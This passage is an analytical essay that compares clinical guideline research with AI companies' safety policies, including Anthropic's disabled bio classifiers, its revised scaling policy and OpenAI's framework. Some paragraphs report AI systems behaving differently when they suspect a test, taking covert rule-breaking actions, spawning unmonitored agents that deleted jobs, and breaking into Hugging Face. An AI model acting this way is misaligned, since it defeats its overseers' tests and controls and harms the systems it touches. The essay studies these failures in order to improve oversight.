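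Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell (1993) reviewed 59 rigorous evaluations of clinical guidelines. All but four found that doctors' practice improved significantly. Only 11 of the 59 measured patient outcomes, and nine of those found an improvement.

Grimshaw and colleagues (2004) reviewed 235 studies and found that most ways of introducing guidelines worked, but only modestly. Reminding doctors at the right moment typically increased the share of patients who got the recommended care by about 14 percentage points, and sending doctors educational material typically increased it by about 8. Lugtenberg and colleagues (2009) reviewed Dutch studies and found that practice improved in 17 of the 19 that measured it. Patients' health improved slightly in six of the nine that measured it.

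Showing that people follow a guideline is much easier than showing that it helps. Suppose a treatment reduces a patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%, and a new guideline raises the share of patients who get it from 60% to 70%. The overall death rate then falls from 8.8% to 8.6%, and a trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Many useful guidelines will therefore never have direct proof that they save lives, which makes them hard to tell apart from useless ones.

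AI companies are in a worse position because they can't count catastrophes before and after they adopt a policy. They can measure whether people follow it, so honest measurement of compliance is very important.

### What Michigan did besides the list

Doctors already knew Pronovost's five steps. Atul Gawande, the senior researcher on the first surgical checklist study, reported in *The New Yorker* in 2007 that Pronovost had nurses at Johns Hopkins watch doctors insert catheters for a month. The doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients. The hospital then authorized the nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step.

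The Michigan program did the same, except in emergencies. Each unit also chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the supplies together on a cart, and asked every day whether each patient still needed a catheter. Units regularly received their own infection rates. Hospital executives also fixed a problem that a nurse couldn't have fixed, even with a perfect checklist. Gawande reports that fewer than a third of the units stocked chlorhexidine soap, so the executives got it for them.

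In *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009), the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues, including Pronovost, objected that people were crediting Michigan's success to a simple checklist alone. They thought the checklist helped because it came with a change in how doctors and nurses dealt with each other. A nurse takes a risk when she tells a senior doctor to start again, and she will do it more readily if the hospital has promised to back her up.

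Mary Dixon-Woods, Charles Bosk and others expanded this account in *Explaining Michigan* (2011). Hospitals joined partly because others were joining. Their staff met and talked regularly, and came to see infections as preventable rather than as an unavoidable result of intensive care. Nobody wanted the worst numbers in the group. The program's leaders relied mainly on persuasion but could be firm with units that didn't do their part.

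This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the program had succeeded, and one of the people who proposed it had run the program. Matching Michigan, the English program, was a better test because Dixon-Woods and other colleagues (2013) observed units while it was under way. They found that it changed practice substantially in very few units. Many staff saw it as one more government demand, and some thought they had already solved the problem. The steps were much the same as in Michigan, but staff didn't feel the program was theirs.

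Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that the English units took blood samples in different circumstances and interpreted the definitions of infection differently, so two units with the same number of infections could report different rates. The researchers saw little deliberate cheating. Peer pressure can work even with imperfect numbers, as long as staff believe them, but many staff in the English units didn't.

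Michigan's units compared how many patients had infections. Ontario published how often hospitals reported using a checklist, a number that a hospital could improve just by filling in more forms.

### Adapting the protocol to make it work

The sociologist Marc Berg watched doctors and nurses use protocols, and argued in *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997) that staff often can't follow them to the letter. A protocol's author can't foresee every situation, so its users have to fill in what is missing, change the order of steps and sometimes ignore one.

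A chemotherapy protocol might allow the next dose only if the patient's white blood cell count is above a certain level. If a patient who has traveled three hours is just below that level on a Friday afternoon, the doctor might repeat the test, give the dose anyway because the count is clearly rising, or ask the patient to come back on Monday, which breaks the protocol's schedule. Each choice departs from some part of the protocol, so a doctor who followed it literally would be unable to proceed.

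In *Standardization in Action* (1997), Stefan Timmermans and Berg argue that the same protocol can work in hundreds of hospitals because staff in each one adjust it to their own patients, equipment and routines. They call this "local universality". Strictly forbidding such adjustments wouldn't make practice uniform, in their view, because staff would either abandon the protocol or adjust it without telling anyone.

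This helps explain why the surgical checklist study let hospitals translate the list and adapt it to the way they work. But some changes are harmful, as when a team skips introductions because everyone knows each other, and then a new anesthetist is afraid to speak up. To the team, a harmful shortcut can look as sensible as a good adaptation. Hospitals need a way to find out what staff have changed, and staff will only admit to changes if they don't expect to be punished for every departure from the text.

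### A patient with five diseases

Following guidelines perfectly can itself cause problems. Cynthia Boyd and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, none of them unusual at her age. They worked out what would happen if her doctor followed the published guideline for each disease.

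She would take 12 drugs in 19 doses at five times of day, at a cost of $406 a month. She would also have a long list of instructions on diet, exercise and self-monitoring. Some of the drugs could interact with each other or make one of her other diseases worse. Few patients could keep this up, and doing so might not be good for them.

Each guideline was reasonable for someone with one disease, but most had little advice for older patients with several. The trials behind them had often excluded such patients, so the evidence was indirect in GRADE's sense. Boyd and colleagues also worried about plans to pay doctors by how well they followed guidelines, because a doctor who sensibly left out three of the woman's 12 drugs would look worse than one who prescribed them all.

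AI companies write separate policies for separate dangers, and these can conflict. Anthropic summarizes its models' reasoning before showing it to users, to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this also makes it harder for users to see what a model is doing. Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because someone may spread an attack over many innocent-looking requests. That will upset customers who chose its service expecting it to keep no data. Someone has to choose between these aims, because neither policy settles the conflict on its own.

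### The classifiers that were off

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large gap between its policy and its practice. The most important biological safeguards it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 were classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations in real time and block dangerous content. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presented them as the main way to make the model harder to jailbreak.

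The policy allowed exceptions because some people have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic described in its February 2026 Risk Report how it vetted these users by hand. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Government users with security clearances could also use models without the classifiers. In November 2025, Anthropic tightened the process by requiring large organizations to justify access for individual employees.

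*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms to rate and write conversations to help train Claude. They had about 133 million exchanges with the models, and most of them could ask whatever they liked. Outside vendors had hired and screened the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got one of these jobs.

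The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended for internal use, because its own researchers sometimes need to work without the classifiers. On the contractors' traffic, the setting exempted thousands of people whom Anthropic had never vetted. It was the kind of local adjustment that Timmermans and Berg describe, used where the reason for it no longer applied.

The same setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's reviewers therefore saw no alarms from the contractors, and would have seen none whether or not the contractors behaved well.

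Other checks could have caught the problem. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same things everywhere. The February report doesn't list the contractors' platforms among the places tested. In 2025 Anthropic also planned to use more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks in finished conversations, but by February 2026 it had given this less priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough.

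To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had to search everything people had typed during those 11 months. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately attacked the model. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

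This is fairly reassuring. Anthropic thinks a novice would need help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and someone asking dangerous questions for that long would probably have triggered at least one flag. But a careful attacker might have asked only questions that sounded harmless, and Sonnet 5 could have missed those.

The classifiers were off for the contractors until April 2026. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for non-novel biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". In the February report, Anthropic wrote that if the classifiers stopped working, this would be worse than a period in which anyone could find a jailbreak online, and that it expected this to be rare. The classifiers had already been off for the contractors for about nine months when Anthropic published that report.

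Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders were unlikely to discover it. Its main concern now, which Mowshowitz shares, is that it may have similar gaps it hasn't found. There is some evidence for that. The same report describes an AI agent that started other agents with their permission checks turned off, because of old instructions nobody had updated. No monitoring covered them, and staff noticed only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which the company discovered when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

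The medical studies suggest that more detailed rules wouldn't have helped much here. Anthropic's policy already said that unvetted users shouldn't have unrestricted access, just as Michigan's doctors already knew they should wash their hands. The company needed to measure directly whether the safeguard was working. One forbidden test question, sent every day through every access route to a model, would probably have exposed the gap within a day of its opening. The person who sends the question should also be able to shut off any route that lets it through without first convincing the team that depends on that route, just as a Michigan nurse could stop a doctor.

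## How written rules are gamed, outgrown and rewritten

Regular checks would have shown Anthropic that its classifiers were off, but once people know what a check measures, they start working toward the measurement, and it may become a worse guide to what matters. A rule can also stop working even when nobody is trying to get around it, because the world changes or its author rewrites it.

### Antibiotics within four hours

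American hospitals had this problem with a target for treating pneumonia. In 2004 Houck and colleagues published a study of 13,771 older patients who hadn't taken antibiotics before coming to the hospital. Of those who got a first dose within four hours of arriving, 6.8% died in the hospital, compared with 7.4% of those who waited longer. Around the same time, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began using treatment within four hours as a measure of quality and publishing each hospital's results.

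The difference in deaths may have had another cause. Frail patients with pneumonia may arrive confused and without a fever, so doctors take longer to diagnose them. These patients are also more likely to die regardless of when treatment starts. Metersky and colleagues (2006) reviewed the records of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia and judged that 22% of the cases were unclear enough at first to delay treatment.

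A hospital's score was the share of its pneumonia patients who got antibiotics in time, and it left out patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and trouble breathing, and 50 of them have the disease. If the doctors wait for X-rays, they might treat 35 of the 50 in time and score 70%. If they give everyone antibiotics at the door, they score 100%, and the 50 people who didn't need the drugs aren't counted. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause severe diarrhea and make bacteria more resistant. A doctor who has already decided a patient has pneumonia may also stop looking for the heart failure that is making the patient breathless.

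Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital for pneumonia before and after the four-hour antibiotic target. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Welker and colleagues (2008) also found that diagnoses became less accurate after the time limit for giving antibiotics was cut from eight hours to four, and patients in that study did not get antibiotics significantly sooner.

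National figures are more reassuring. Friedberg and colleagues (2009) studied about 13,000 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005 and found no rise in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after public reporting began. Some hospitals may have responded badly while most did not change what they did.

Medicare extended the limit to six hours in 2007 and dropped the measure in 2012. Doctors still try to treat pneumonia quickly, but they no longer have a deadline that rewards them for treating people who don't have the disease.

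### Tests that models have seen or recognize

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

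An AI model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this by writing more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular test of grade-school math. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well on them as on the originals. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested Astra on browser flaws too recent to be in its training data.

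How much memorization matters depends on the test. A model that has memorized a virology exam looks more dangerous than it is, and the company may add safeguards it doesn't need. Memorizing the right answers to a test of honesty is worse, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that did this, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use through its training. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for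 people.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this reasoning made it behave better. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model suspecting a test, and that part might disappear when it thinks nobody is testing it.

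Developers want high scores on most benchmarks but low scores on dangerous-capability tests, because a high score there means more safeguards and perhaps a delay. They can get a low score without cheating. For example, a team might spend three weeks improving its set-up when a model does badly on a coding benchmark, but only three days when the same model does badly on a test of bomb-making.

Keeping test questions secret and replacing them often helps prevent memorization. Medicare could also have published how many patients without pneumonia received antibiotics, to catch needless use. Similarly, an AI company can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in records of real use. A large gap would suggest that the tests were misleading.

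### How long a guideline lasts

Rules also go out of date even when everyone follows them honestly. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) checked 17 clinical guidelines from a US government agency against newer research and expert opinion. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the last.

They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, but that 90% are still valid after 3.6 years. Guidelines seem to stay valid for a few years and then go out of date quickly. If they expired at a constant rate, a tenth would be out of date after only 11 months. The researchers therefore recommended reviewing them every three years. The sample of 17 guidelines is small, but a hospital can use estimates like these for planning.

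Summaries of research can go out of date sooner. Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews and found that 23% needed updating within two years. For 7%, the evidence requiring an update was already available when the review was published.

AI evaluations often have that problem. METR estimates that, over the long run, the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 196 days. At that rate, it would double almost 11 times in 5.8 years. An evaluation whose hardest task took a person one hour would then need one that took about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year.

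Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how quickly she had to give up a forecast. In January, the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. She predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous model.

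The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it covered everything Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. If a test has only ten tasks of a certain length and a model completes five, the model's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A company with a 24-hour threshold couldn't have told from METR's estimate whether the model was far below the threshold or well past it.

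METR had just written harder tasks, the obvious solution, but it acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Cotra guessed in the same essay that her colleagues might struggle to write software tasks hard enough to last through the year.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models should take longer to outgrow a task like this than a coding problem, but a computer can't easily check the answers. A company that replaces an outgrown automatic test with an open-ended one therefore brings back some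 of the expert discretion that the automatic test had removed.

Anthropic had the same trouble with biology. It wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. Passing the tests didn't show the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

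### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

This ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy that month. Until then, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on February 24, no longer included that promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the text of version 3.0 with version 2.2. They work at GovAI, which researches AI policy.

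| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | A ladder of AI Safety Levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | Safeguards for the next capability level only |
| Protection against theft by governments | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI research | A model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher | AI that doubles the pace of progress |
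| Required argument at that threshold | An "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | None, though Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" to the industry |

Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards for biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do. It also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Besides the Risk Reports, it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more problems than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious and says it will grade its progress in public, but they aren't "hard commitments".

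The old policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and kept cyber operations under assessment. The new one mentioned none of these and gave little explanation for the omission. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Six months later, the company disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

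### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a clear threshold, it could add safeguards, publish its evidence, and use that evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. But it could never show that a model had clearly crossed one, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, but being unable to rule out a crossing was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

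The higher safety levels also looked impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protecting models from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. If Anthropic paused until it reached that level of security, less careful developers might take the lead.

Staff also have a strong incentive to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring a crossing could shut down the company's main business. In the earlier example, where missing safeguards did nine times as much harm as unnecessary ones, a 10% chance of a crossing was enough to justify acting. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from missing safeguards and the public the rest, its own interest is to wait until the chance is about 53%. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which the company's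 target is to stay under the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many parts of Anthropic to work on protection against jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But he thinks the higher levels distorted the company's plans and risk assessments without making anyone safer, because nobody could see how to meet them in time. He also thinks a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and mainly help its competitors, though he doesn't rule out pausing in other circumstances.

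On November 10, days after warning that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met. By then, meeting the threshold no longer required a pause. This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right, but the company was also about to sell shares and had legal reasons to disclose the risk.

### The people who had relied on the promise

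Some people had defended Anthropic or made career decisions because they believed it would stop if its models became too dangerous. Many of them felt it had broken its word. Critics recalled employees describing the policy as a way of tying Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that the company gave this impression and is responsible for it.

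The text had always included an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. With several companies close behind, that condition would probably have been easy to meet. A careful reader could have known that the promise was weaker than it sounded, although the exception was in a footnote rather than the main text.

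In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz set the broken promise aside and assessed the new policy as if it were the first. He liked some of it, including the new category for sabotage by AI models and the extra approvals from the board and the trust. He also accepted that Risk Reports were more likely to be honest if they couldn't block a release.

But he pointed out that nothing else in the policy would block one either. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety only when it is ahead of its competitors, and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Its plans don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. He also worried that a company that hasn't promised to pause won't remain able to do so in practice, and that there is now no threshold between what models could already do in February and a doubling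 of AI progress. He wrote that maximum flexibility for the company requires maximum trust in it.

Williams and Freund also opposed the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and eventually used the exception. The exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. They thought openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one that nobody would follow.

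They still wanted more from Anthropic, such as a minimum budget for the work in its Roadmap or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Neither would require Anthropic to solve an impossible security problem or wait for its competitors. They were also somewhat reassured that Anthropic hadn't lowered its existing safeguards. That was true of the written policy, but the biological classifiers were off for Anthropic's contractors at the time.

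Both sides have a point, and they mostly disagree about what a threshold is for. Attaching a huge penalty to a threshold makes it a worse source of public information about how dangerous a model is, but without the penalty it does little to stop a dangerous release. The new policy seems to me better at informing the public and clearly worse at stopping dangerous releases. Milder consequences might have kept some of both benefits. For example, Anthropic could have promised to delay a release by 60 days after a model crossed a threshold, while outsiders reviewed its safeguards.

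### Rules that depend on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

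A clause like this can let the least careful company influence other companies' safeguards. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests, and the first two have such a clause. Either of them could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the third. They could argue that this makes little difference, because an attacker would use the third company's model anyway. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards encourages stronger protection, but only when the cost is similar. Both kinds of clause also require a company to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, which is hard to find out from outside.

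The argument about attackers makes some sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless company. It makes much less sense for harm that a model causes on its own. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That break-in would have been no less harmful if a competitor had worse safeguards.

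After the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It mainly covered when a model was safe to release, and required safeguards during development only if the model reached the Critical level. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

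OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its written rules. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

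Anthropic relaxed its policy before the old rule could force it to stop. OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks before it had a new rule, which is some evidence against the idea that no leading company will ever slow down alone. The evidence isn't strong, because the pause was short, OpenAI kept doing other research, and it had just had an embarrassing accident. Karnofsky had doubted only that a policy like this would make a company slow down significantly.

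### What it costs to change a rule

A company will keep an inconvenient rule as long as following it hurts the company less than changing it in public. Anthropic followed its old policy when that meant building classifiers, which was expensive but possible. Pausing, perhaps for years, would have hurt Anthropic far more than the criticism it got for changing the policy, so it changed the policy. Critics of the new policy argued that a promise isn't a promise if its author can change it at any time. That is too strong, because the old rule did bind Anthropic up to a point.

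Publishing the rules exposes a company to criticism when it changes them. Williams and Freund could list the changes because both versions were available, and Mowshowitz endorsed *Time* magazine's description of the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge.

But a company known for its caution has more trust to lose than one that never promised much, so the companies that write the strongest rules get the most criticism for weakening them. Others may conclude that it is safer to write vague rules from the start. Critics also tend to focus on the biggest change, and far fewer people noticed that Anthropic had stopped mentioning nuclear weapons. Despite any trust it lost in February, the company had what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO" that autumn.

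The law makes it slightly harder for companies to rewrite their safety frameworks. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it explains why. Companies have also started to keep their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) explains how it complies with California and EU rules in a Frontier Governance Framework, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company might therefore be able to drop its most ambitious promises without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

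A mandatory delay would make it harder for an AI company to weaken its safety policy. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their own pay, but the change takes effect only after the next election. An AI company could similarly let stricter rules apply immediately but make weaker ones wait six months. It could still fix a badly written rule, but it couldn't relax one right away to release a model it had already finished. The company might sometimes be stuck for six months, a long time in AI, with a rule that everyone agrees is pointless. It might also write weaker rules in the first place, knowing they would be hard to relax later.

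## What outsiders can check

A company's promise to wait six months before relaxing a safety rule would mean little if outsiders couldn't tell which rule it was following in the meantime. People who don't trust an expert tend to ask for something they can check themselves, such as a number or a written procedure. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt numbers and explicit rules mainly to satisfy such people.

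### Why engineers started counting

Porter thought that outside pressure, more than better science, makes a profession more quantitative. An engineer whom everyone trusts can announce that a canal is worth building, but one with powerful critics needs a calculation that the critics could repeat. Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Fixed rules also make it easier for outsiders to second-guess an expert, so professions usually refuse such rules when they are secure enough to do so.

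Under a 1936 law, the US Army Corps of Engineers was supposed to build flood defenses only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railroads and power companies that stood to lose business disputed its figures, as did other federal agencies with plans for the same rivers. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and would prevent $9 million of flood damage. It fails the test unless the engineers also count $2 million for boating on the new lake. The Corps could decide what to count case by case while it had few opponents. Once its rivals were calculating their own figures, the Corps and the other agencies spent years negotiating common rules.

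France's state engineers, the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, were better mathematicians. One of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring the benefits of public works in 1844. But their greater mathematical skill did not lead to stricter rules. They were an elite from the country's most selective schools, and few outsiders could challenge them, so they used calculations to inform their judgment rather than replace it.

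In 1853, when many life insurance companies were opening and failing, a British parliamentary committee looked for a simple way to tell which ones could pay their future claims. Leading actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, openly defended their judgment and told the committee that no fixed rule would work. They argued that someone experienced had to judge each case, because a company that insured only people who had passed a medical examination would see fewer deaths than a standard table predicted, and one with poor investments would earn less interest than its rivals. They were right that judging a company's finances was difficult, but they were also protecting their own position.

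After a large insurer called the Albert collapsed in 1869, Parliament passed a compromise law. It left actuaries free to choose their methods but required companies to publish their accounts, including the mortality table and interest rate they had assumed, so that another actuary could redo the calculations.

AI developers' behavior fits Porter's account fairly well. At a summit that governments had organized, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks. In February 2026, after the US government had lost interest in safety rules, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That autumn, after a summer of embarrassing incidents, it invited outside evaluators into its offices. But tests were going out of date in early 2026, which would have pushed Anthropic back toward relying on judgment, whatever outsiders thought. Porter's account also leaves out companies that write rules to control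 themselves. Anthropic describes its public safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities might otherwise crowd out.

Anthropic is now in a position similar to the actuaries'. In its policy, the company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is probably true, and it also leaves the company more freedom.

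### Checking the paperwork

Even when outsiders get to check something, it may not be what they care about. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made this criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), after it had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge surgery or teaching directly, so they check the organization's system for controlling its own quality. An inspector might confirm that a hospital has a hand-washing policy, a committee that reviews it and signed training records, without learning whether staff wash their hands.

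Power thought organizations could respond to such audits in two harmful ways. Some set up an office that produces records for the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Others reorganize the work itself around what auditors can see, so that teachers, for example, spend time documenting lessons instead of preparing them. Power also noticed that when auditing fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

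Anthropic's policy includes a yearly third-party review that "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." The reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, and that the board received a copy. The February 2026 report could have passed all three checks even though Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for its contractors for about nine months.

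Such a review is still useful because it can find faults that a company can't dispute, such as a missing signature, even if experts never agree on whether a risk is "low". Anthropic is also open about the review's limits. But an investor or legislator who hears that Anthropic passed its annual review may take that to mean its models are safe.

### What the laws require

California's legislature first tried to regulate the outcome with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design the precautions and disclose their evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and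 public bodies verify their claims.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union enforces its AI Act partly through a Code of Practice that developers can choose to sign.

| Law or code | Takes effect | Does it fix a safety level? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No. Developers must follow their own framework | Published frameworks, incident reports to the state within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
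| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No. Developers must follow their own framework | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | No. Developers must follow their own framework | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | No. Developers set and justify their own limits on risk | The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and request corrections |

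The American laws contain exact numbers that are easy to check, but none of these numbers limits how dangerous a model may be. California's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

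The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers can already register with the state, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

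Companies that are legally required to follow their own frameworks have an incentive to write vague ones. A company that promises to test every model each month violates its framework if it misses a month, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" could test half as often and probably still comply. California could reduce the problem by requiring more detail, and Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make.

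The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors only compare a company's records with its framework, they will be doing what Power criticized. The audits will add more if auditors also test the safeguards directly, because they could then discover one that isn't working.

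Of all outsiders, Europe's regulators have the most power to check for themselves. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. But each company decides how much of each risk to accept and explains why. Martino Lena objects that the Code also lets the company decide what counts as an adequate explanation. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it was relying mainly on Astra's good behavior. A regulator can read that in the published documents, but the Code doesn't set a limit on how much monitoring can be lost.

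The AI Office can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to correct a problem, so it could in effect set a safety level case by case. It would then have to decide, as the companies do, which tests to run and how to interpret them. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies.

### What METR could see

METR, an American evaluator, has already had something like that access. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

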